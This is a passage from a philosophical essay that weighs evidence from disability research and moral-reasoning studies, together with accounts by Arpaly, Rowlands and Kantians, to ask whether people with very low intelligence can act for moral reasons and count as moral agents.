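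This doesn't mean that any particular person is more intelligent than their score suggests. Joan can carry a biscuit to Pat and can hit her in the face, so weak hands are unlikely to explain why Joan does badly at pointing to pictures. The man with cerebral palsy understands everything, so a tester who gave him the same score as Joan would have learned very little about him.

### Looking for hidden literacy

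Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell (2024), in *Literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, tested whether 31 autistic teenagers and adults with little or no speech could spell, without asking them to say or write anything. The participants played a tablet game in which letters lit up one at a time and they had to tap each letter as quickly as possible. In some rounds the letters spelled out a sentence that the researchers had just read aloud, and in others they lit up in a meaningless order. People who can spell should be faster when the letters make a sentence, because they know which letter comes next.

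About half of the participants were faster, according to The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity*. This was five times as many as expected, according to Disability Scoop's *Nonspeaking People With Autism May Know More Than Previously Thought* (2024), which implies that researchers had expected about one in ten. The researchers conclude in the University of Virginia's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak* that others have seriously underestimated nonspeaking autistic people's capacity for language and learning.

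*Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, a critique on a website about facilitated communication, objects that there are much simpler ways to test literacy, such as seeing whether people can write or type a note. It also points out that the participants used Spelling to Communicate, a method in which they point to letters on a board that a helper usually holds. They had therefore practised with letters far more than most nonspeaking people, so the fact that half of them could spell is weak evidence of how many others can. Practice may also explain part of the result, because people who have spent many hours spelling out English words might learn that H often follows T, and get faster at tapping it, without understanding the sentence.

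Still, the game probably detected some knowledge of spelling that an ordinary IQ test would miss. That is a good reason not to dismiss people who don't speak, but it doesn't support premise 1, because a nonspeaking person who can read and spell may have ordinary intelligence.

### Facilitated communication

Several outside researchers told The Transmitter they worried that people would use the study to defend a controversial method of communication. The worry goes back to facilitated communication, in which a helper holds or steadies a disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while the person types. The Australian educator Rosemary Crossley developed it in the 1970s, and it spread in the United States from about 1990. People who had been thought severely disabled began to produce fluent sentences, and some parents believed they were talking to their child for the first time.

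A tester can find out who is writing by asking about something the helper doesn't know. In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Wheeler and colleagues did this with twelve autistic people and their helpers at a residential centre in New York State. The helper and the disabled person each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and neither could see the other's. When the pictures differed, none of the typed answers named the disabled person's picture, and several named the helper's. Other controlled tests gave the same result. The helpers were generally sincere. They were moving the other person's hand without realising it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board.

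The American Psychological Association declared in 1994 that facilitated communication had no scientifically demonstrated support. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association called it a discredited technique and told its members not to use it. It also advised against the Rapid Prompting Method, in which the helper holds up a letter board and gives prompts instead of touching the person's arm. Spelling to Communicate works similarly. A helper who never touches the person can still influence the answer by shifting the board or reacting as the person's finger gets near the right letter.

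*Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing to nonspeaking autistic people* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026) calls for more research. The Jaswal Lab's *Jaswal et al. (2024)* says that most nonspeaking autistic people never get an effective alternative to speech that uses language, and that typing could be one. That is a strong reason to teach people to type, and also a reason to check who is writing. The check is simply to ask the person to type what is in a picture that the helper hasn't seen. If a helper held Joan's wrist while she typed "I'm sorry I hit you", the apology might well be the helper's, so Pat couldn't tell from it whether Joan was sorry.

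### Two opposite errors

People who say nothing can still think. S.A. is one example, and so is anyone with cerebral palsy who follows a conversation but cannot join in.

The opposite error is to assume that everyone who seems severely disabled has a normal intellect hidden inside. Amy Lutz, a historian of medicine with a severely autistic son, calls this the "intact mind" assumption. She told the journalist Daniel Akst that it rests on the belief that severe cognitive impairment does not really exist and some people's minds are merely hard to reach. Her book *Chasing The Intact Mind* traces the idea from late nineteenth-century psychoanalytic theories through parents' memoirs.

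Lutz holds that profoundly autistic people typically have great cognitive impairments and are still valued members of the community (34th Street, 2023). The publisher's description of her book *Chasing the Intact Mind* (Rightsdesk) adds that the search for an intact mind repeats an old form of discrimination, which tied people's worth to their intelligence. Lutz is probably right about the typical case, but that does not settle any individual case, and some of the people in Jaswal's tablet study may well have had abilities that nobody had noticed.

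The intact-mind assumption is also a problem for the argument about moral agency. Suppose a care worker sees Joan comfort Pat and says that there must be a normal mind in there somewhere. The care worker means this as a compliment, but it makes sense only if someone with very little intelligence could not have comforted Pat out of kindness, which contradicts premise 1. Someone who defends Joan's dignity this way may not notice that they have given up the claim that she can be kind as she is.

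To avoid both errors, researchers would have to assess Joan's intelligence and her conduct separately. A tester could demonstrate each task instead of explaining it, and let her answer with whatever movement she controls best. Some tasks should be easy enough for her to pass, because failing a harder one is then better evidence of what she cannot do. The homesigners' failure on the biscuit test is informative partly because they had shown in easier rounds that they understood the game. The tester should also find out what Joan understands from speech alone, without gestures or a familiar routine to help her.

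Other observers, who don't know the results, could record how Joan treats people when nobody prompts her or guides her hand. The switch studies show that such records are possible. If she kept failing simple tasks presented in a form that suited her, but still responded to other people's distress in new situations, neither a hidden intellect nor the absence of a mind would easily explain this.

### Knowing without being able to say

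Researchers who do all this could still look for the wrong sort of knowledge. In *Metaepistemic Injustice and Intellectual Disability*, Catala (2020) argues that philosophers writing about who counts as a knower have concentrated on propositional knowledge, which takes the form of a statement, such as knowing that Pat's sister is ill, and so have left out people with intellectual disabilities. Catala argues for including other kinds of knowing. People with intellectual disabilities would then count as epistemic agents, roughly beings who can acquire and share knowledge, and others could do them an injustice by ignoring what they know.

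*La reconnaissance des savoirs marginaux* (Garrau, 2025) reviews a later book in which Catala discusses practical, tacit, bodily and emotional knowledge. People can show such knowledge through a gesture, a facial expression or the way they behave. Joan may know how firmly to put a hand on Pat's back and when to take it away, much as a cyclist knows how to balance. Verbal tests of moral reasoning would not detect this knowledge.

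Catala's account makes it easier to credit Joan with knowledge, but not all knowledge of how to handle people is moral. A con artist, for example, may be good at calming a nervous customer. To show that Joan acts for a moral reason, one would also need evidence that she calms Pat for Pat's sake.

If knowing how to comfort someone is a form of intelligence, Joan is more intelligent than her test results suggest, and she is no longer a clear case of moral agency with very little intelligence in that wide sense. She could still be a moral agent with very little general intelligence. Someone who widens the meaning of "intelligence" to include her skill with Pat would have to apply the same wide meaning to machines. Success at mathematics would then not be enough to show that a program is intelligent in every sense that matters.

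## What tests of moral reasoning show about IQ

The strongest evidence that moral agency depends on intelligence comes from tests that ask people to explain why an act is right or wrong. People with higher IQs tend to give more mature explanations, and people with intellectual disabilities score far below most others. These results count against premise 1, that some people with very low intelligence act for moral reasons, only if someone has to be able to explain a moral reason in order to act on it.

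### Scoring a reason

Most of these tests grew out of stage theories of moral development. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began this work with a 1932 book on how children judge right and wrong, and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended it to adults. Kohlberg described six stages that people go through in order as their logical reasoning develops, so under his theory, moral reasoning should improve with intelligence. Critics objected that the theory reflected Western liberal values and men's ways of thinking about morality, and that it left out emotion. John Gibbs, another American psychologist, cut the stages to four, dropping the most advanced kind of reasoning because people rarely reach it in any culture.

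Gibbs and two colleagues also wrote a short test, the Sociomoral Reflection Measure – Short Form. Its 11 questions cover promises, telling the truth, family and friends, saving lives, property, obeying the law and punishing people who break it. One asks how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The person answers "very important", "important" or "not important", and then says why. Only the reason affects the score. Here are four invented answers from people who all said "very important":

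| Stage | What the reason appeals to | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority, fixed rules or punishment | "You get told off if you don't." |
| 2 | Deals and favours | "He might do something for you one day." |
| 3 | Other people's feelings, care and good conduct | "He trusts you, and he'd be hurt." |
| 4 | Rights, responsibility, conscience and the needs of society | "Nobody could plan anything if people's word meant nothing." |

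A trained scorer gives each reason a number from 1 to 4, averages the numbers and multiplies by 100. Scores range from 100, for someone who gives only Stage 1 reasons, to 400, for someone who gives only Stage 4 reasons. Scores from 175 to 225 count as Stage 2 and scores from 275 to 325 as Stage 3, with transitional stages in between. A person gets a score only if they offer a usable reason for at least seven of the questions.

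In *The psychometric properties of the Socio-Moral Reflection Measure*, Langdon, Murphy and colleagues (2010) checked whether the test works for men with intellectual disabilities. The men in the study had an average IQ of 59. When they retook the test two weeks later, their scores were fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers had expected better results from a second test, which did not require the men to put reasons into their own words. In one part, the men heard a story about a boy who is looking after his baby sister when his friends invite him to play football. They then judged which of several shorter stories, and which of several messages, had the same moral. The test's reliability was only 0.20 for the men with disabilities, compared with 0.70 for men without disabilities. Although the test required less speech, the men still had to keep the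 first story in mind while comparing it with the others, and some seemed to be guessing.

### Eighty men in four groups

The clearest comparison of moral reasoning with IQ comes from Langdon, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Relationships Among Moral Reasoning, Empathy, and Distorted Cognitions*. They tested 80 men in the east of England, in four groups of 20. The men with intellectual disabilities and no known criminal record used day services or community teams. The offenders with intellectual disabilities lived in secure hospitals, and all had been convicted in a Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes in England. The researchers recruited the offenders without disabilities through the probation service, and the men with neither a disability nor a record through a university, partly from its non-academic staff.

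| Group | Average IQ | Moral reasoning, all questions | Moral reasoning, law question | Empathy (out of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability, no record | 58.8 | 186.6 | 122.5 | 14.7 |
| Intellectual disability, offenders | 62.9 | 224.4 | 186.8 | 13.6 |
| No disability, offenders | 89.5 | 288.7 | 292.5 | 16.9 |
| No disability, no record | 103.3 | 331.9 | 353.1 | 16.0 |

Men with intellectual disabilities averaged Stage 2 in moral reasoning, whether or not they were offenders. Offenders without intellectual disabilities averaged Stage 3, and non-offenders without them scored slightly higher. Across all 80 men, IQ accounted for 74% of the variance in moral reasoning scores, and each additional IQ point was associated with about 2.8 more points on the moral reasoning test.

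That figure probably overstates the link in the general population. Half of the men had an IQ below 70, compared with about 2% of people, so IQ varied more in this sample than it does outside it and could account for more of the variance in moral reasoning. Within narrower groups the link was much weaker. In the 2010 study, Langdon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 both among the men with disabilities and among those without, which corresponds to 19% of the variance. McDermott and Langdon's *The moral reasoning abilities of men and women with intellectual disabilities* found 16% among 68 people with mild disabilities. These figures understate the link in the general population, because people within each group have similar IQs. If the relationship is the same at every level of IQ, correcting the three studies for their different spreads of IQ gives roughly 40% to 60% for the population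 as a whole, which is still a strong link.

The researchers also estimated how the four groups would compare if they all had the same IQ. On most topics, the differences were no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every man with a disability had an IQ below 70 and every other man had one above it. The estimate therefore assumes that the trend on one side of 70 would have continued on the other.

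The gap also depended heavily on the topic. When the question was about family or friends, the men with disabilities and no record averaged 211, 111 points below the men with neither a disability nor a record. On the law question, the gap was 231 points. Low intelligence may make laws harder to understand than friendships. But some of these men had probably never signed a lease, served on a jury or had much say in the rules they lived by, so they would have had less practice thinking about what laws are for.

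### Offenders who gave more mature reasons

Among the men without disabilities, offenders gave less mature reasons than non-offenders, as many earlier studies of young offenders had found. But offenders gave more mature reasons among the men with intellectual disabilities, averaging 224 points compared with 187 for the men with no record. The offenders' slightly higher IQs would explain only about 11 or 12 points of the difference. McDermott and Langdon found the same pattern in a sample that included women. Allowing for IQ, the offenders in their study probably scored between 24 and 49 points higher than the non-offenders.

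*Moral reasoning theory and people with intellectual disabilities* (Langdon, Clare and Murphy, 2011) had already proposed an explanation, which is that the relationship between moral reasoning and crime is an inverted U, with most crime in the middle. Suppose three men each find a wallet. The first reasons at Stage 1 and leaves it alone, because taking it is against the rules and would get him into trouble. The second reasons at Stage 2 and takes it, because he needs the money and the owner has never done anything for him. The third reasons at Stage 3 and hands it in, because he imagines how worried the owner must be. On this proposal, some people with intellectual disabilities keep out of trouble because they reason at the earliest stage, while people with borderline intelligence, just above the range for a disability, are more likely to break the law.

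The answers to the law question fit this idea. The men with disabilities and no criminal record averaged Stage 1, and the offenders with disabilities averaged Stage 2. Two studies of people without disabilities also give it some support. McDermott and Langdon cite one in which offending rose and then fell as IQ increased, and the 2010 paper by Langdon and colleagues cites one of schoolchildren in which those at both ends of the moral reasoning scale behaved best.

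Other results fit the curve less well. The offenders without disabilities averaged Stage 3 on the law question, a stage at which the curve predicts little crime. Both groups with disabilities averaged Stage 2 on the test as a whole, though only one group had a criminal record. The researchers explain this by pointing to three of the 11 questions, those about property, law and punishment. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if they had said in advance which questions would matter.

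A bigger problem is that the study tested each man once, after any crimes. The offenders with disabilities were in hospital, where staff may have taught them to give better reasons. National Elf Service's *Is a moral reasoning programme for offenders with intellectual disabilities effective* describes such a programme at a secure hospital unit. Seven men with intellectual or other developmental disabilities worked in groups for 12 weeks on distorted thinking, social skills and moral development. A man who had been through such a programme might well score 224, but he could have scored much lower at the time of his crime.

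The groups may also have differed in ways that have little to do with morality. Staff who accompany a man everywhere leave him few chances to steal, and if he hits someone, they may not call the police. Men who can explain themselves may be more likely to stand trial. To test the inverted U, researchers would have to measure people's reasoning when they are young and follow them for years, which neither study did.

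### Empathy and excuses

The 2011 study also measured empathy, which may matter more than reasoning in deciding whether someone like Joan acts for moral reasons. The men answered yes or no to 22 statements, such as "Seeing a man who is crying makes me feel like crying." Both groups with intellectual disabilities averaged about two points lower than the two groups without. The offenders with disabilities scored significantly lower than both groups without disabilities. The men with disabilities and no record scored significantly lower than the probation group, but not the men with neither a disability nor a record.

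This is only tentative evidence that low intelligence goes with somewhat less concern for others, because the scale's internal consistency, which measures how strongly answers to its items correlate, was only 0.64. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, and Langdon and colleagues call the figure problematic. They had adapted a children's questionnaire because they knew of no empathy measure that worked satisfactorily for people both with and without intellectual disabilities.

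The low reliability does not by itself explain the lower scores, because random error usually hides differences between groups instead of creating them. Misunderstood statements might explain them. For example, a man who feels upset when he sees someone punished has to answer no to "I don't feel upset when I see someone being punished for breaking the rules", which already contains a "not". If men with disabilities made more mistakes on items like this, they would seem less empathetic than they are. In any case, empathy correlated only modestly with moral reasoning across the whole sample (0.33), far less than IQ did (0.86).

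A third questionnaire measured self-serving thoughts, such as blaming others or playing down the harm one has done. Across the whole sample, men with more mature moral reasoning agreed with fewer of these thoughts. But the offenders with disabilities agreed with more of them than the men with disabilities who had no criminal record, even though the offenders had higher moral reasoning scores.

### Children, and an IQ test without words

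Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, found no link between intelligence and morality in interviews with 129 German children aged six to eight. The children were recruited from ordinary schools and from programmes for gifted children, and their IQs ran from 82 to 145. None was chosen for having a disability. The IQ test used only shapes and patterns, so a child didn't need a large vocabulary to do well.

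The children saw four picture stories, in which a child refuses to share, steals sweets, hides someone's property or picks on someone. For each story, they said whether the act was okay and how they would feel if they had done it, and gave a reason for each answer. Every child said every act was wrong. The researchers distinguished moral reasons, such as "because that would hurt him", from reasons about getting into trouble or getting what one wants. The correlations between IQ and giving moral reasons ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

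In each story, at least 77% of the reasons were moral, which left the cleverer children little room to do better. On the questions about feelings, children scored higher if they said they would feel bad for a moral reason, such as having hurt someone. Total scores on these questions covered the whole possible range, but their correlation with IQ was only 0.04. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.2, but one like the 0.44 among the British men is very unlikely.

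Part of the difference is in the scoring. In the German study, "because that would hurt him" earns full marks, while on Gibbs's test only reasons about rights and society reach the top stage. A child who cares that stealing hurts people would do well on the first measure even if she could say nothing about the rule of law. Beißert and Hasselhorn say that interviews and questionnaires in Kohlberg's tradition measure something more like philosophising about moral problems. They cite other researchers who think that one of these, the multiple-choice Defining Issues Test, only measures verbal ability.

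Verbal ability probably doesn't fully explain the men's results, and something about reasoning seems to affect them too. In 2010, Langdon and colleagues also tested spoken language, using tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Among the men with disabilities, moral reasoning correlated slightly more strongly with language (0.53) than with IQ. But when the researchers adjusted for language, the men with disabilities still scored well below the others on every topic. When they adjusted for IQ instead, the gap remained significant only on the topic of law, although a small difference in total scores also remained.

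Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that their result may reflect a threshold. Children may need a certain amount of intelligence to understand that stealing sweets is wrong and why, but intelligence beyond that makes no difference. This is a small-scale version of the threshold view of moral agency. It is hard to test with these children because even the lowest IQ in the study was not very low. A child of seven and a half with an IQ of 82 reasons very roughly like an average child of six, whereas clinicians compare adults with severe intellectual disabilities to children of two to four. The study supports the idea that intelligence matters little above some level, but it doesn't show what that level is.

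Many older studies found that gifted children reason more maturely about morality. Beißert and Hasselhorn object that these studies often relied on teachers to say who was gifted, and that many never measured intelligence. A teacher might choose children who are conscientious or come from well-off families, and such children might do better on a moral test for reasons other than intelligence. In *Intelligence and Moral Development*, Fair and Fasko (2025) review research going back to 1941 and find similar problems with how researchers chose participants and measured intelligence.

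Fair and Fasko distinguish the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure from "mindware", the rules and strategies people learn for thinking. Someone can have plenty of ability and still lack the right mindware, or have learned something harmful. They retell a story from Gibbs about Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag. It held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother, and he was determined not to let anyone take them. His peers pointed out that he had no reason to think she would take them, and that he hadn't considered her side. Mac could give a clear reason for what he did, but he needed the habit of asking how things looked to her, which he could learn without becoming more intelligent.

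Fair and Fasko also consider a broader meaning of "intelligence". In this sense, the habit would make Mac more intelligent because it leads to better answers to moral questions. As with Joan's skill at comforting Pat, counting the habit as intelligence would leave open whether morality depends on general intelligence.

### Noticing right and wrong

Before people can give a reason, they have to notice that a situation involves right and wrong, an ability researchers call moral sensitivity. *Moral Sensitivity of Young People with Intellectual Disability* (Otrębski and Czusz-Sudoł, 2022) measured it in 267 Polish people aged 16 to 30, 58% with a mild disability and 42% with a moderate one. The test has ten illustrated stories about everyday situations. For each one, the person says who did something right or wrong and what it was, and points out as many moral features of the story and picture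 as possible. *Development and Validation of the Moral Sensitivity Inventory for Intellectually Disabled Persons* says the test requires no reading. *Development and validation of the Moral Sensitivity Inventory* (Otrębski and Sudoł) reports a reliability of 0.89, much better than the British empathy scale's.

The participants' scores varied widely. They did best at noticing whether people in the stories understood their own behaviour and how it affected others, and more than a quarter scored high on this. They did less well on respecting other people's property and following principles and norms. The British men with disabilities and no criminal record also scored lowest on property and the law. Two different tests in two countries thus suggest that people with intellectual disabilities find it easier to see why hurting someone is wrong than why breaking a rule is. Joan would need only the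 first kind of understanding to comfort Pat for a moral reason.

Judging someone else's act often requires considering what they intended as well as the harm they caused. *Moral judgement and aggressiveness in children and adolescents with intellectual disability*, a study of 60 pupils in specialised schools, found that they gave more weight to the consequences of an aggressive act than to the person's intention. It also found that aggressive pupils gave consequences even more weight and had more trouble taking another person's point of view. A pupil who ignores intentions will blame someone who trips and spills a drink on him as much as someone who pours it on him deliberately, and may hit either of them.

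Understanding other minds may therefore matter more for conduct than being able to justify rules, but the evidence from offenders is mixed. Hammond and Beail (2017), in *Social-moral awareness and theory of mind in adult offenders*, tested how well people with intellectual disabilities understood what others think. Those who did better also had higher moral awareness scores and were more likely to be non-offenders. An earlier study had suggested that, among people with intellectual disabilities, offenders were better at this than non-offenders. Hammond and Beail say that researchers still need better ways to measure this ability in people with intellectual disabilities.

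### Giving a reason and acting on it

In Langdon's studies, IQ predicts how well people explain moral reasons far better than those explanations predict their behaviour. Among young offenders without disabilities, there is good evidence that less mature moral reasoning is associated with crime. In people with intellectual disabilities, the link seems weaker and may even be reversed. McDermott and Langdon found that people with higher moral reasoning scores had more emotional and behavioural problems, a relationship that accounted for 9% to 15% of the variance, depending on the measure. This may be only because the offenders in the sample had both higher scores and more problems. Even so, the finding does not support the idea that people who can justify good conduct will behave better.

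One possible reason is that people are not always right about why they act. An overview of moral judgement by R2 Resilience (2022), a programme for building resilience, notes that the reasons people come up with may have no effect on their behaviour. For example, a man with a mild intellectual disability might never break a promise to his sister. When a researcher asks why, he says that you get told off if you do. He may be repeating what carers have told him for forty years, but actually keep his promises because he remembers her face when he once let her down. His answer would then score at Stage 1, although his motive belongs to Stage 3. A con artist or a language model could give the Stage 4 answer, but it would not tell us how either treats people.

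The tests can still be useful for studying moral agency. Someone who can give reasons can take part in arguments about what to do, answer a complaint and change their mind when they hear a better reason. If moral agency requires these abilities, as the more demanding accounts hold, the tests measure part of it, and that part depends heavily on intelligence. If moral agency requires only acting for a moral reason, the tests measure an ability that often accompanies it in adults who can talk.

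Tests of moral reasoning provide almost no evidence about adults who can't answer the questions. Langdon's studies included only people who could consent to take part and could speak or write their answers, and the Polish sample included no one with more than moderate disability. The trend among the 80 men would reach 100, the lowest possible score, at an IQ of about 22, near the bottom of the range for severe disability, but no one with an IQ near that took part. If a researcher read the 11 questions to Joan and she said nothing, the researcher would have to discard her test under the scoring rules rather than give her a score of 100, and how she treats Pat would not be counted.

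## Acting for moral reasons without being able to state them

Suppose Joan carries a red scarf everywhere and gets upset if anyone else holds it. One evening Pat is crying. Joan puts the scarf in Pat's lap and goes to bed without it. She can't tell anyone why. Many philosophers would say that someone isn't acting morally if she can't ask herself whether she ought to do what she is doing. Others think it is enough if Pat's distress moves Joan. If acting for a moral reason requires asking that question, then premise 1 is probably false of Joan and of everyone like her.

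### Why acting morally might require reflection

Aristotle argues that doing what a virtuous person would do is not enough for acting virtuously. The person must also know that the act is virtuous, choose it for its own sake and do it from a settled character (quoted by the philosopher Mark Rowlands in *Good Dog?*, The Philosophers' Magazine). Kant requires freedom. According to *The problem of the Kantian line*, a person in Kant's sense can act independently of outside causes and follow a law that comes from their own will.

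According to Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, a frightened animal is aware of the thing it fears, while a rational being is also aware of being afraid and of wanting to run, so she can ask whether she should. *The problem of the Kantian line* divides this ability into pulling back from an impulse, understanding one's options, having values to judge them by, reasoning from those values to a decision, and imagining where each option would lead. Several of these plainly draw on general intelligence.

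Rowlands, who rejects the argument for this requirement, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A being that cannot examine its motives has no control over them.
2. A being with no control over its motives is not responsible for acting on them.
3. A moral motive is one that a being ought to follow or ought to resist, and nobody ought to do what they cannot do.
4. So a being that cannot examine its motives cannot act morally.

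The argument doesn't require people to stop and think every time they act. A man who runs into a burning house to fetch a baby still acts morally, because he could have questioned his impulse even though he didn't. Joan fails the test only if she is unable to question hers, which is likely but hard to establish.

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, note that Korsgaard's account leaves out many humans as well as other animals. *The problem of the Kantian line* discusses small children, some very old people and people with profound intellectual disabilities. Other writers had worried that adults would have no duties to anyone outside Kant's line. The paper adds that people outside the line would also have no duties to adults, so a child who used adults for target practice would be doing nothing wrong.

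The paper accepts Kant's threshold for responsibility but gives other reasons to treat children as responsible. Children learn to take responsibility only by practising, just as an opera singer needs training as well as a mature voice. Nobody can tell exactly when a child crosses the threshold, so it is safer to treat every child as a person, just as someone who knew that one white bead in a basket was a real pearl would keep the whole basket safe. These would also be good reasons for the staff to thank Joan. But the paper acknowledges that they only justify acting as if someone were responsible, so they can't show that Joan deserved the thanks.

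Rowlands objects to step 1. Examining a motive gives people control over it only if they control the examination, and often they don't. In *Moral Animals?*, a review of Rowlands's book on the subject, Hooley mentions evidence that people's moral judgements vary with their surroundings, even with whether a place smells clean. People can also have motives for judging their own motives kindly. Rowlands concludes that reflection only moves the question of control from the motives to the reflection itself.

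This is a good reply to the view that reflection creates control where there was none, but reflection might still add to the control a person already has. A man who notices that he is about to shout at his son because he is tired can wait until morning. If he couldn't notice this, he would probably shout. If reflection does add control in this way, Joan has some control, but less than most people.

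Rowlands also questions step 3. A smoker who can't quit still ought to quit, in the sense that quitting would be prudent. In a similar sense, he says, a dog ought to pull an injured companion off a busy road because that would be a good thing to do, even if the dog can't control whether it does so. A Kantian could answer that it would also be good if rain fell on a burning house, but rain doesn't act morally. The difference must lie in the dog's motive, so Rowlands needs an account of which motives count as moral.

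### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

*Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) gives the best-known account in which moral motives don't require reflection. An act's moral worth is how much praise or blame the person deserves for it. Kant's example is a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty brings in customers. He does the right thing but deserves no particular credit. Kantians conclude that he would deserve credit only if he charged fair prices because it was right.

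Arpaly disagrees and imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Despite this motive, Ron deserves no credit either. He and the grocer both act for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes their acts right. A fair price is right because of what it does for the customers, and sparing Tamara is right because she is a person.

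Huckleberry Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, shows that someone can deserve credit without any wish to do right. Huck is a white boy who is helping Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, he believes this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse to keep helping, finds none, and decides to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he puts this down to weakness. On Arpaly's reading, talking to Jim on their raft has led Huck to see him as a person like himself, though Huck has never consciously thought this. That is why he can't betray Jim, and also why betraying Jim would be wrong. So Huck acts for the right reason, and deserves praise, while believing he is doing wrong.

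Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, thinks that Huck is merely soft-hearted and can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly accepts that Huck would deserve no praise if his reluctance were like the pull people feel towards animals with big eyes, but she claims that he deserves it if he holds back because Jim is a person. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) defends Kant by crediting Huck with an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, which forbids using people merely as means. But if someone can be committed to a principle while consciously believing the opposite, it is hard to see why they would need to be able to state it. This defence would bring Kant's view closer to including Joan.

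Huck's case shows that someone can act for a moral reason without judging the act to be right. It doesn't show that someone unable to make such judgements could do so, because Huck can talk and argue with himself, and he understands what stealing is. Arpaly's account suggests how such a person could. Huck's opinions about right and wrong pushed him towards betraying Jim, so they can't be why he deserves credit. If he had never been able to form such opinions, he could still have seen Jim as a friend. This seems right, provided that seeing someone as a friend doesn't itself depend on concepts that Huck learned through language.

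Arpaly says little about people with very low intelligence, but she treats good will and intelligence as separate things. According to *Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, she and Timothy Schroeder wrote in 2013 that even a perfectly virtuous person could have an intellectual disability. In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly remarks that someone with good will may act wrongly because of low intelligence, and that they would not be to blame if the low intelligence wasn't their fault.

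She does not extend it to dogs. Borchert and Dewey quote her as writing that a dog cannot grasp or track such things as respect for persons, or even friendship. They think this brings back the intellectual demands she had removed for Huck. Their example is Scarlett, a cat who went into a burning building for her five kittens and came out with burned eyelids. Scarlett has to be sensitive only to her kittens' pain. Their pain explains both why she went in and why it was good to save them.

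They concede that nobody saw what Scarlett did inside, and they use her story as an illustration instead of as evidence. The theoretical point, which doesn't depend on her story, is that a being sensitive to fewer morally important things can deserve praise for fewer kinds of act, but may still deserve it for some. Joan may have no idea of a right or a contract. To give up the scarf for a moral reason, she only has to see that Pat is upset and want that to stop for Pat's sake.

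### Moral emotions and caring

Rowlands (2012) agrees with Arpaly that a moral motive doesn't require reflection, but draws a different conclusion about moral agency. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a lecture published in Spanish, he defines a moral agent as a being that is responsible for its motives and acts, and so can be praised or blamed for them. He calls a being a moral subject if it sometimes acts from moral motives, whether or not it is responsible for them.

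To separate motives from responsibility, he imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him so that he longs to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". He mops because he wants to, but he deserves no credit for it. Similarly, an animal might help another out of compassion without deserving credit.

For Rowlands, these motives are emotions that are appropriate only if some moral claim is true. If Smith is indignant that Jones snubbed him, his indignation is out of place unless Jones was wrong to do it, but Smith doesn't need to have that claim in mind. Likewise, compassion for Pat makes sense only if Pat's suffering matters, and Joan can feel compassion without forming that thought. In an imaginary example of Rowlands's that Hooley describes, Myshkin feels for people in trouble and reliably helps them, but he can't ask himself whether his feelings are the right ones to have. Rowlands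 counts him as a moral subject but not a moral agent.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska asks which motives are really a person's own. In her view, when people care about someone, their emotions depend on how that person is doing. A woman who cares about her father is glad when he succeeds and sad when he suffers. An addict may feel that his craving happens to him, but Jaworska argues that nobody can be a bystander to their own caring in this way. Harry Frankfurt's account of persons requires them to think about their desires, but caring does not. Her examples of those who can care without such reflection include young children and people with Alzheimer's disease. She also argues that the ability to care is enough to give a being the full moral standing of a person, which concerns what others owe it, not how well it acts.

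### What the scarf would show

For Aristotle, Joan's gift would be virtuous only if she knew it was good and chose it for that reason. For Korsgaard, Joan would need to be able to step back from the impulse and ask whether to follow it. If she can't, both would have to say that Pat was lucky that Joan's impulses are gentle.

If Pat's distress was Joan's reason, the gift has moral worth on Arpaly's account, and the more deeply Joan cares, the more worth it has. Arpaly names three rough signs of how deeply a person cares: what she feels, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her from acting. Staff could look for all three in someone who doesn't speak. Joan's giving up the scarf is a good example of the third, since she badly wanted it.

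A single evening would still be weak evidence. Arpaly compares Huck with the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record moments of compassion that he regarded as weakness. If Goebbels had once been too tired to resist his compassion and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he might have acted for the same reason as Huck, but his concern would have been so shallow that he would deserve little credit.

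Rowlands would say that Joan acted from a moral motive but may not be a moral agent. According to Hooley, Rowlands thinks moral agency comes in degrees, depending on how well someone understands what they are doing, its consequences and how to evaluate them. Below some level of understanding, a being is not responsible at all. He would therefore reject premise 2, the claim that whoever acts for moral reasons is a moral agent.

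On Jaworska's account, the gift is Joan's own if it comes from lasting care for Pat. Joan would also have to show concern at other times for how Pat is doing. She might, for instance, brighten when Pat comes home, or keep going to the door when Pat is in hospital.

Arpaly and Rowlands disagree partly about what "moral agent" means. Rowlands includes responsibility in the meaning, and he denies that animals are moral agents partly because he doesn't want courts to put animals on trial and sentence them to death, as they once did. But people can deserve admiration without being fit to stand trial. Borchert and Dewey point out that whether someone is praiseworthy is different from whether anyone should praise them. If a moral agent is a being whose conduct can reflect well or badly on it, giving up the scarf is enough to make Joan one, as long as she did it for Pat's sake. Whether others may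 blame or punish her depends on further conditions.

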